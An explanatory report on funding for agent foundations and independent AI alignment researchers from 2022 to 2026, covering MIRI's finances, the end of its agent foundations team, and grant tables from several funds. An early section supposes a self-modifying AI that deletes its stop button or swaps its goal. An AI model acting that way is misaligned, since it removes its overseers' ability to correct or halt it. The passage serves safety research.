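# Whether agent foundations and independent alignment researchers regained funding after 2023

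## Agent foundations, independent researchers and what counts as regained funding

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are, how they reason about themselves and the world they are part of, and when their goals stay stable. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. The field is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend, and it developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It produces mostly definitions, theorems and essays, which require no laboratory and little computing power, so its costs are mainly people's pay. A handful of donors have covered these costs for most of the field's history.

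### An agent that can rewrite itself

Suppose an AI system is built to stop when an operator tells it to, but can also edit its own code. Tests on the current system can't settle whether it will leave that safeguard in place, because the question concerns versions that don't exist yet.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) points out that an agent would want its future self to work towards the same goal, since that makes success more likely. This holds only if the agent scores possible futures by its current goal. If it scores them by whatever goal it will hold later, it has a reason to swap its goal for an easy one. Keeping its goal also doesn't make an agent safe, because it could still delete the stop button for getting in the way.

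In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat like tiles across a floor. They reduce the question to whether the agent trusts its later self, meaning that it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied the problem for agents that reason by formal proof, and found an obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove the action safe. Before it hands over to a rewritten version of itself, it needs to know that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. It can't check every future proof, so it needs a general principle that any claim its axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem rules this out. If a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic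 proves "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it also proves P. A system that asserted the principle for every P would therefore prove every P, including false ones.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that a machine planning to edit its source code therefore cannot affirm that even its reasoning before the edit is sound. One option is to bar the machine from editing parts of its code, but this avoids the problem more than it solves it.

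Another approach is to replace proof with probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not constrain agents who reason probabilistically, but he gave no positive result. Demski and colleagues offer some. Their first concerns an agent that picks a complete policy π, a rule with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Some policies include self-modification. For each of those there is another policy, eff(π), with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The result assumes that only outward behaviour affects the outcome, so π and eff(π) have equal expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore have higher expected utility than every policy that leaves the agent intact, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

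This result is weaker than it sounds, because "never strictly prefers" allows indifference, and an indifferent agent might rewrite itself anyway. The agent also has no later self to trust, since it settled everything at the start. Demski and colleagues concede this second point and then consider an agent that decides one step at a time, which requires stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call all this "mathematical sketches", a long way from practical advice. The sketches came twelve years after the 2013 obstacle, and a donor to agent foundations is funding progress at roughly that pace.

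### Neighbouring fields, and the trouble of judging the work

Theoretical alignment research includes agent foundations and other alignment work that relies mainly on theory, such as learning theory, complexity theory and game theory. Experimental work studies existing AI systems by training them, probing their internals or trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly backs individuals and small projects, paid for all of these in February 2023. Its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists three grants from that month. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for six months on "formal alignment and agent foundations". Liam Carroll received $8,000 to explain singular learning theory to computer scientists. That theory is a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn, so the work is theoretical but not about agents. Joseph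 Bloom received $50,000 for experimental work, looking for circuits inside decision transformers, a type of neural network.

People who care about the self-rewriting problem argue that experiments on current models don't resolve it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats human-feedback training, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and runtime guardrails as correction signals, which work only while the agent can still learn from them. An agent that controls how it learns and which edits to itself it accepts may lose that ability. This is a reason to think the problem matters, but it isn't evidence that theorems about tiling will solve it.

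Funders have found the work hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda. When Open Philanthropy (2017) raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, it said it had also had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of the research. Oliver Habryka, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a learning-theoretic account of agents. Habryka admitted that he had engaged relatively little with the central work and had found nobody who could explain it in a straightforward way. He based his decision on references and Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. Grants based on trust in a person are probably among the easier ones to cut when money is short.

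### How an independent researcher earns a living

An independent researcher works on alignment with funding from grants or donations and is not employed by a company, university or research institute. Funders sometimes use "independent" more broadly. OpenAI uses "independent alignment research" to mean research outside the frontier labs, which can include work in university departments, so money announced under that label may not reach anyone who is self-employed.

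The usual payment is a stipend, a fixed sum for a stated period and project. Stipends in the Long-Term Future Fund's list commonly last three, six or twelve months. When setting the amount, the fund's managers often start from about 70 percent of what they expect the researcher would earn in industry. The stipend doesn't include health insurance, an office or administrative help, and Habryka thought self-employed pay should be 20 to 40 percent higher to compensate. If a donor can give only to registered charities, a charity acting as fiscal sponsor receives the money and administers it for the researcher. When the stipend ends, the researcher applies again.

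Alexander Turner received $30,000 from the fund in 2020, $30,000 in 2021, $31,500 in 2022 to top up a fellowship, and $220,000 in 2023 for a full year. Over that period, his research moved from theorems about when AI designs seek power to experiments on the internals of models. He would therefore remain in a count of funded people but drop out of a count of people funded for theory.

### Who paid before 2023, and what FTX took away

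MIRI's accounts show how few donors the field depended on. MIRI (2020) announced a grant of $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. With the remainder of an earlier grant, this brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budget. In 2021 two donors with cryptocurrency fortunes together gave more than that. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4 million. Both 2021 figures come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025.

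Individuals relied on smaller grants. According to the survey, the median AI safety grant was $257,000 at Open Philanthropy and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. But the Long-Term Future Fund got about 45 percent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who had never applied to Open Philanthropy could still be funded partly by it.

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The survey estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, including $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022) that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Recipients then had to return many of the donations made after 11 August.

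Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which address humanity's long-run future, including AI risk. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, wrote that 40 to 70 percent of the money those programmes had granted in the previous 18 months would have qualified under the higher standard adopted after the pause. The reasons for raising the standard included the loss of other funders, a fall in Meta's share price and a growing number of applicants. Karnofsky, then the organisation's co-chief executive, still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, so Open Philanthropy could spend more while also turning away more applicants.

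### Four tests of "regained"

The simplest test compares the total dollars granted each year. One very large grant to a single organisation can raise that total enough to pass the test, even if everyone else in the field gets nothing. The second test is the field's share of all AI safety funding, which helps to distinguish renewed interest in theory from a general increase in AI safety funding. If grants for agent foundations rise by half while AI safety funding triples, the field has more money but half its former share.

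The third test is the number of people supported, since a single big grant can raise the funding total while supporting few people. But this test counts a summer visitor the same as someone with two secure years, so the fourth test is the terms of the funding: how long the money lasts, whether the recipient can renew it, and who chooses the topic. In 2026 AE Studio advertised a fellowship paying $12,000 for eight weeks, or about $6,500 a month, to work on research directions from the organisers' alignment team. Matt MacDermott's 2023 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid $24,000 for three months on agent foundations, or $8,000 a month. Kosoy's $100,000 covered half a stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, for a total of about $8,300 a month. Monthly pay is similar in all three cases, but Kosoy, unlike the fellows, had two years to work on her own agenda.

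The first three tests also require a decision about who belongs to the field. The narrow count is the total of grants to people and groups whose main work is agent foundations. The broad count adds grants for other theoretical alignment research. Even the narrow count takes judgement, because some people work on the theory of agents under other names. In the Long-Term Future Fund's list for January 2022 to April 2023, four grant descriptions contain the words "agent foundations", and those grants total $74,019, or 0.6 percent of the $13 million the fund recommended. That total leaves out Kosoy, Daniel Herrmann, whose $64,000 grant was for a doctorate on agents embedded in the world they reason about, and John Wentworth, whose $180,000 grant was for a year on how agents might come to share the same abstractions. All three belong in the narrow count, and including them raises it to about $418,000,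 or 3.2 percent. Carroll's grant for learning theory belongs only in the broad count.

The choice of baseline year matters at least as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field received $10 million in 2022, $4 million in 2023 and $7 million in 2025. Its 2025 funding is 75 percent above the 2023 level but still 30 percent below the 2022 level. Since "regained" means getting back what one had, 2022 is the right comparison; a rise from 2023 shows only that funding stopped falling. But funding in 2022 is hard to measure because recipients spent some FTX grant money and never received, or had to return, other amounts. Including every FTX grant therefore overstates the total, and excluding them all understates it.

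The low point is also hard to identify. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) appealed for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund on 29 August. By 13 September, donations of about $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching raised to $3.3 million, had eased the larger worry for the next six months.

### What the evidence can show

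An institution's own records are exact but cover only one employer. Grant lists name recipients and amounts, but they may omit private gifts such as MIRI's anonymous $15.6 million. They can also omit recipients who ask for privacy. The Long-Term Future Fund left out 52 such grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, more than three times the larger of the two narrow totals above. Long grants also distort the yearly figures. Open Philanthropy's 2021 figures include an $11 million grant that funds a Berkeley research centre for five years.

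Funders issue calls for proposals before they spend the money, and FTX's unpaid commitments are a reason to wait for the list of recipients before counting it. Headcounts can include people whose funding is not on any list, but they are little help in judging pay or security. Funders' reports explain why the standard for grants changed, but they often also ask for donations. Bergal and colleagues ask donors for at least $10 million in the same document that lists the grants.

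Researchers' accounts are the best source on funding terms, though the researchers usually have a stake. In July 2023 Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had gone from lacking good projects to lacking money within a month or two. The claim rested mostly on word of mouth, and Wentworth's own one-year grant dated from the previous September. It was still probably right, since the Long-Term Future Fund held just under $1 million in reserve that month, about what it had been spending every month that spring.

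## How MIRI ended its agent foundations team in 2024

When grants ran short in 2023, agent foundations researchers employed by MIRI were better off than independent ones because MIRI was still funded by large donations from 2021. But they lost their jobs when the team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, and they had to look for grants.

### Research drops to third place

MIRI had changed direction before. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then shifted its main effort in 2017 to a more engineering-heavy programme. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, judged that this programme had largely failed. According to MIRI (2024), the first cuts to its alignment research came in late 2020 and 2021, so they began while donations were unusually high.

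MIRI (2023) announced new leaders and a change in its top priority from technical research to warning the public about AI, though it would still support some technical research. Malo Bourgon, who had run its operations, became chief executive, Soares became president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, became chair of the board. The three disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each a separate budget for it, in addition to the research that MIRI funded as an organisation. A research team at MIRI therefore depended a good deal on whether one of a few people believed in its work.

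In January 2024 Bourgon ranked MIRI's new priorities as policy first, communications second and research third. The policy goal was to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and communications was mainly a means to that agreement. MIRI's leaders had become more doubtful that technical alignment work would produce useful results unless policy gave the field more time. They had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they expected.

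Their forecasts explain much of the doubt. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Work on the obstacle from Löb's theorem has moved more slowly than that, so anyone who believed the median forecast could think highly of the research and still expect its results to come too late.

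At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the change. In a note that MIRI published alongside the new priorities, the dissenter argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage beyond the short term. They wanted more experimental work and more help for regulators, and thought MIRI could draw on its experience in agent foundations to give regulators theoretical frameworks.

### The departure

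In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it inside MIRI. As AI capabilities advanced, both had grown more doubtful that this type of work would yield significant results in time, and they had turned to other things. MIRI praised the team's research and gave no financial reason for the decision.

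MIRI's leaders had considered redirecting the team to other questions or making it an independent group with MIRI as fiscal sponsor, funded only by donations made specifically for it. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) lists $416,870 in restricted funds for AI Impacts at the end of 2023 and $166,395 a year later. MIRI turned down both options for keeping the team and explained only that parting ways "made the most sense".

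The decision took months. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that engaging with it, and later applying for grants and jobs, had used up much of the research time in the first half of the year. During the same period, Stewart (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI's communications team was near the end of another hiring round and expected to grow significantly over the coming year.

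### MIRI's money

People often see the team's departure as another funding failure because it came so soon after AI safety donors had cut back, and MIRI's income makes this look plausible. The figures below for 2020 to 2024 come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and those for 2025 come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| Year | Contributions and grants received | Spending | Net assets at year end |
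|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |
| 2025 | $2.3 million | $7.7 million | $12.4 million |

From 2022 to 2024 MIRI received $3.4 million and spent $18.7 million, so new donations covered 18 percent of its costs. But it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and said that its smaller research ambitions and the donations it received in 2020 and 2021 had made one unnecessary. Its low income from 2022 to 2024 is therefore weak evidence that donors had turned against MIRI or agent foundations.

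MIRI was drawing down its savings in 2024 but could still comfortably pay its staff. It began the year with enough money for nearly three years of spending. In December, after the team had gone, it projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and dropped its plan for a fundraiser because it had no urgent need of money. The audited reserves were slightly lower, at $15.2 million, and MIRI spent about $6.5 million that year instead of the projected $5.6 million. Donors had also put time limits on $6.1 million of the reserves, which left $8.7 million that MIRI could use within a year, or about 16 months of spending.

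The best evidence that funding influenced the decision is that, earlier in 2024, MIRI expected its reserves to fall below its target of at least two years of spending by December. They stayed above it because MIRI projected lower spending than planned and its investments did well. But when the leaders were deciding about the team, they still expected to miss the target, and a smaller payroll would have helped.

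Ending the team would not have saved MIRI much money. In 2023 MIRI paid Garrabrant $179,782, plus $26,856 in other compensation. If the team had five members at that rate (an invented number, for scale), it would have cost about $1 million a year, or roughly 5 percent of what MIRI held at the start of 2024. The 2024 filing lists a total of about $520,000 for Garrabrant, although the job ended in June. Payments on leaving could explain the increase, but that is a guess.

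MIRI's later spending is even stronger evidence that it could afford agent foundations and preferred to fund other work. Its research spending fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025, while its outreach spending rose from $0.9 million to $1.8 million and then to $3.8 million. Total spending in the audited accounts, which differ slightly from the tax filings, was higher in 2025 than in 2023. That would be unusual for an organisation that had dropped a team because it couldn't afford it.

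None of this shows whether donors would have paid for the team in 2024. The obvious test was a restricted fund at MIRI that only supporters of agent foundations paid into, but MIRI had declined to set one up. MIRI's worry about donors that year was over communications and policy, because it didn't know how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research in 2019 would also back those. If anything, that was a reason to keep some of the work those funders had liked.

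Part of any increase in grants after 2024 is likely to be replacement for MIRI's payroll. MIRI had been paying the team out of savings from donations recorded in 2021 or earlier, so those salaries did not appear as new funding in 2023. From July 2024 the same people needed new grants. If five of them won a total of $1 million a year, the narrow count would rise by that amount, even though the field would have no more researchers and no more pay than before.

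### Who does the research during a pause?

MIRI's new aim was to halt frontier AI development. A commenter on its newsletter objected that a halt is useful only if people do something with the time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems it believed someone had to solve. Soares and Yudkowsky's position partly answered this, because they thought humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. The commenter had anticipated this answer and argued that those smarter people would still benefit from having as much earlier work as possible.

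Another commenter put the objection in rough mathematical terms and argued that the goal is to maximise the delay before powerful AI multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. On this view, even a long delay gains nothing if the rate is zero. The commenter thought putting all effort into a pause made sense only if the pause would be nearly complete and nearly indefinite, and saw no clear path to one.

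This formula is less damaging to MIRI than it looks, because the team meant to carry on elsewhere and r would not fall to zero. If MIRI was unusually good at lengthening the delay and other organisations could support theorists, dividing the work might raise the product. But MIRI said it ended the team because results would come too late. A successful halt would remove that problem, since slow research gains the most from extra decades. So under MIRI's own plan, it seems natural to have agent foundations research under way when a halt begins.

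A member of MIRI's staff replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to take on more directions in future. The staff member considered the existence of agent foundations "net-positive", but said MIRI's leaders as a group didn't have enough hope in the field to keep supporting it. The staff member sorted possible projects by whether they were alignment work and by whether they had high expected value with a pause or without one. MIRI was open to all four kinds if a project was promising and suited MIRI, or was unlikely to happen anywhere else. Someone then asked which alignment projects might qualify, and nobody in the thread answered.

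The reply gives a fair reason for MIRI to stop spending its own money. Leaders who doubt a line of research shouldn't have to finance it, and they can think a field worthwhile but still see a better use for the money. But the reply is a poor reason for refusing to administer other people's money, which would have required far less hope for the research. A fiscal sponsor does have to give staff time, take on legal responsibility and be associated with the group's work. MIRI never said that these burdens had decided the matter, so the objection still holds for fiscal sponsorship.

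### A home of its own

Some supporters of the research were glad that the team was leaving MIRI. One commenter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, because the research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems could soon help with it, but decided against publishing the letter after talking to the team. The commenter reasoned that an institution devoted to agent foundations could raise money, control its budget and choose its agenda independently, whereas at MIRI the team was "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". Another commenter thought that separation would suit both sides, because MIRI could take political risks without involving the researchers, and the researchers could approach donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

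The events of 2024 support the first of these arguments. The team relied on Soares and Yudkowsky, so MIRI ended it when they changed their minds, even though MIRI had money. A separate organisation would not have depended on their views, but it would have depended more on its own donors.

In June 2024, however, no such organisation existed. The unpublished letter's author had spent a few weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship and expected it to work out for most of the individuals, but the team had not settled on a leader or an agenda. For the time being, an umbrella organisation would most likely host people who each pursued their own ideas. Another commenter preferred this anyway, arguing that the researchers should converge on a common agenda only if their exploration led them there.

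So independence made sense in the long run but was little help that summer. On 8 August Demski had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet secured funding. MIRI could have met both concerns by sponsoring the team for a limited period while the researchers built their own organisation. That would have taken some of MIRI's attention, but the researchers would not have had to set up an institution and look for an income at the same time.

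### What MIRI kept, and what donors paid for afterwards

MIRI kept a research programme but changed its subject to technical governance, the study of practical questions that laws and treaties on AI raise, such as how one country could check that another was obeying a limit on AI development. MIRI's tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), describes its research as technical work in the service of AI governance. The three publications it names from that year cover what tests of AI systems can and cannot do to prevent catastrophes, the assumptions behind such tests, and the verification of international agreements. The return does not mention agent foundations, although the team worked at MIRI for half of 2024.

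MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so the fall in its research spending understates the fall in theory work. The $1.8 million for 2025 went largely to people studying treaties and regulation. Late that year, MIRI told donors that it still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment work. By June 2026, it reported six new technical governance papers, a sample treaty for a global halt, and a daily AI news service. The latest posts listed on MIRI's website in autumn 2026 concern policy and public communication.

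In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million to "improve the conversation about superintelligence" (MIRI, 2025). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. Returning donors supplied 62 percent of the $1.8 million, so a fair number of old supporters had accepted the new strategy. Together, the donations and matching funds reached only 57 percent of the target. MIRI suggested that a weak cryptocurrency market had reduced giving from cryptocurrency holders.

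Larger gifts followed within weeks. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026, and soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. His gift alone exceeded MIRI's total contributions and grants from 2022 to 2025. Together, the two gifts about doubled the net assets MIRI held at the end of 2025.

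MIRI recovered strongly by total dollars, the first test of regained funding, although its 2026 gifts remain well below the $25.8 million of 2021. Agent foundations did not recover with it. Donors gave this money to an organisation that had publicly moved to advocacy and governance, so the money belongs in neither the narrow count nor the broad one. A list that sorts grants by recipient could easily include it by mistake, especially since the notes to MIRI's accounts for 2025 still describe its work as studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

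## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists, 2023 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose matching pledge helped MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, has also funded researchers who still work on agent foundations. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. After each round, the fund publishes a table listing nearly every recipient, with the amount, purpose and receiving charity for each grant. Since 2024 it has also broken down each grant by the panel of evaluators that wanted it. This detail makes the tables the best public record for tracking individual theorists and small groups from year to year.

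The tables record recommendations, which can differ from payments. Tallinn can drop a grant that proves hard to arrange, and some recipients receive more than the evaluators recommended.

### How estimates become grants

Applicants first ask for a speculation grant, a fast early payment that one of a group of trusted people can approve. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, so a refusal at this stage usually means the application won't be evaluated. Most successful applicants receive this money within a month of approval, while the full round takes six to eight months.

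In the full round, evaluators use the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each evaluator estimates how valuable one more dollar would be to each applicant, given how much the applicant already has. This value usually falls as funding grows, because a group's first salary matters more than its fifth. The software goes through the evaluators in turn, each time giving some of that evaluator's money to the applicant for whom the evaluator rates the next dollar most valuable. The evaluators then argue about the results and revise their estimates. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators, which determine how much money each of them directs, and can adjust the final amounts.

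The fund designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In a hypothetical case, one of six evaluators would give a theory group $120,000 and the other five would give it nothing. Averaging these amounts would give the group $20,000, but in the S-Process the one enthusiast can give it the whole $120,000, if enough money remains after the enthusiast's higher priorities. This design suits agent foundations, which most grantmakers find hard to judge and a few people value highly.

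Since 2024 the fund has divided its evaluators into three panels. The Main Track has six evaluators, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The Freedom Track focuses on concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track on people who have little power. Any panel can fund any eligible applicant, so a mathematician can get money from the Freedom Track for work that isn't about freedom. The fund allocates a further share through a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates.

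A speculation grant counts towards the amount the evaluators later recommend. The applicant receives anything recommended beyond the grant, and keeps the whole grant if the recommendation is lower.

In 2025 the fund added matching pledges. An applicant could take some or all of its grant as a pledge and choose the deadline and the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar of outside donations. The software gave these applicants a boost because it factored in the outside money a pledge would attract. In effect, they could accept some risk in exchange for a larger figure in the table.

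Independent researchers must also have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply, because the fund can't recommend money to an individual without one.

### One grant in 2024, seven in 2025

The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists only one grant that clearly belongs in the narrow count, $103,000 for Eisenstat Research Directions, the work of the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. Agent foundations therefore got about 0.5 percent of the $19.01 million recommended in the round.

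The table in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists seven such grants to six recipients. The Fairness Track contributed to none of these grants.

| Recipient, 2025 | Main Track | Freedom Track | Simulated average evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
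| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |
| All seven | $634,000 | $691,000 | $342,000 | $1,667,000 |

AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, serves the field rather than one research agenda, as its name suggests. Its two grants support separate projects. CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Vanessa Kosoy's group and continues Kosoy's learning-theoretic work. Lorell works with Wentworth.

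By the narrow count, agent foundations therefore received $1.667 million of the $34.33 million in 2025, or 4.9 percent. The dollar amount is sixteen times the 2024 figure. The fund's growth explains little of the increase, because at the 2024 share, agent foundations would have received only about $186,000 from the larger round.

Eisenstat's programme accounts for more than a third of the 2025 total. Half of the programme's money goes to MIRI and half to Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor. So MIRI still receives grants for at least one agent foundations programme, although it had declined to host its agent foundations team after June 2024. Neither year's table names Scott Garrabrant or Abram Demski, who both left MIRI with the team, but a listed group could be paying them.

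The narrow total excludes the $1.607 million recommended for MIRI itself as general support, because MIRI had turned to advocacy and governance. Including it would almost double the total.

The fund gave all seven grants as general support, which lets the researchers choose their own topics. But the table doesn't show how long the money should last. Wentworth's $258,000 is generous compared with the $180,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund gave him for a year in 2022 if it covers one year, but it's a pay cut if it has to cover two. The grants also come with no promise of renewal, so past recipients must apply again, usually to different evaluators.

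### Theory more broadly, and money with conditions

The broad count adds groups whose theoretical work is mostly or partly about subjects other than agents. The Alignment Research Center looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Timaeus applies singular learning theory to neural networks, and Simplex uses tools from physics for a similar purpose. The Topos Institute works on category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, and ACS Research studies systems made up of many interacting humans and AIs. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs fellowships that bring people from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety. The remaining groups are Live Theory and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER).

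| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | Matching pledge within the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | none | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS Research | $64,000 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| Live Theory | none | $128,000 | $70,000 |
| ALTER | none | $82,000 | $22,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | none | none |
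| Simplex | $74,000 | none | none |
| Total | $891,000 | $2,426,000 | $1,618,000 |

The broad count, which includes the narrow grants, rose from $994,000 in 2024 (5.2 percent of the round) to $4.093 million in 2025 (11.9 percent).

This probably overstates the funding for theory. PIBBSS and ACS Research account for 42 percent of the 2025 figure, and both support work that isn't theory. Timaeus also runs many experiments. The fund gave these groups general support, so nobody outside them can say how much of the money went to theorists.

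Matching pledges are a bigger problem for the comparison. Two thirds of the money that the broad count adds in 2025 depended on other donors. PIBBSS is the most extreme case, since all but $20,000 of its million dollars was a pledge, and it had to raise $994,000 elsewhere by 30 June 2026 to collect the full pledge. Timaeus chose a rate of 75 cents on the dollar, so it needed about $275,000 from others to claim its $206,000. Altogether, the six groups had to raise nearly $1.6 million to collect their full pledges. The last of their deadlines passed in September 2026, but the fund compiled the table before then, so it doesn't show how much they raised.

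The 2024 round had no matching pledges, so a fair comparison excludes them from the 2025 figures. Without them, the broad count for 2025 is $2.475 million, still two and a half times the 2024 figure. That is 10 percent of the money the fund gave without matching conditions in 2025, compared with 5.2 percent in 2024. The narrow count doesn't change, because none of its seven grants included a pledge.

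Some of the fund's money goes to causes other than AI, so the field's share of the total slightly understates its share of AI safety funding. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis based on the websites of the 89 recommended organisations, puts the AI portion at about $29 million. The narrow share of that amount is 5.7 percent, and the broad share, including pledges, is 14 percent.

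### Three recipients that are hard to place

Three other grantees in the 2025 table might belong in the count: Medronho ($564,000), Missing Measures ($338,000) and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute ($85,000). The fund describes the purpose of each grant only as general support. There seems to be no public description of what Medronho or Missing Measures does. The institute's name suggests abstract theory, but not necessarily about agents.

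Leaving all three out is the cautious choice. If all of them do agent foundations, including them would raise the narrow count for 2025 to $2.654 million, or 7.7 percent of the round. Medronho alone would account for more than half of the increase. If they do some other kind of theory, including them would not change the narrow count but would raise the broad count to $5.08 million, or 14.8 percent.

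The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is the only 2024 grantee whose place in the narrow count is uncertain. The evaluators recommended $53,000 for it, which would bring the count to $156,000. But the institute had already received a speculation grant of $260,000, which it kept. The same thing happened in 2025, when it had an early grant of $235,000 and a recommendation of $85,000. The people who approved the early grants rated the institute much more highly than the evaluators did. If it belongs in the narrow count, agent foundations actually received $363,000 through the 2024 round, not $103,000.

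None of these choices removes the rise between 2024 and 2025, but they make the "sixteen times" figure unreliable because the starting amount is so small that one misclassified grant could triple it.

### Lightspeed Grants and the missing part of 2023

The 2024 and 2025 grants look less like the start of a recovery when compared with 2023 than they do on their own. How much less depends on a second programme, Lightspeed Grants.

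Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund opened Lightspeed to applications in the summer of 2023 to give some applicants much faster answers. Habryka explained in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* that people who approved speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund could also spend those budgets on Lightspeed applicants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes. The programmes had different evaluators, but many of the same people applied to both, so Lightspeed set its grant amounts first and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took them into account to avoid paying twice.

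The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published both sets of grants for the second half of the year in one table. Three entries, totaling $859,400, clearly belong in the narrow count. Lightspeed recommended all three: $493,000 for Orthogonal, a group Tamsin Leake founded to work on formal approaches to alignment; $266,000 for Payor; and $100,400 for a researcher named Jha to work on agent foundations. The broad count adds Timaeus ($455,400), ALTER ($339,900), ACS Research ($243,500), PIBBSS ($186,000) and the Topos Institute ($4,000).

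| Round | Total recommended | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed | $18.78 million | $0.86 million (4.6%) | $2.09 million (11.1%) |
| 2024 | $19.01 million | $0.10 million (0.5%) | $0.99 million (5.2%) |
| 2025 | $34.33 million | $1.67 million (4.9%) | $4.09 million (11.9%) |

The shares for 2025 are almost the same as those for late 2023, so 2024 looks like a one-year dip. Dollar amounts nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025 because the round's total nearly doubled.

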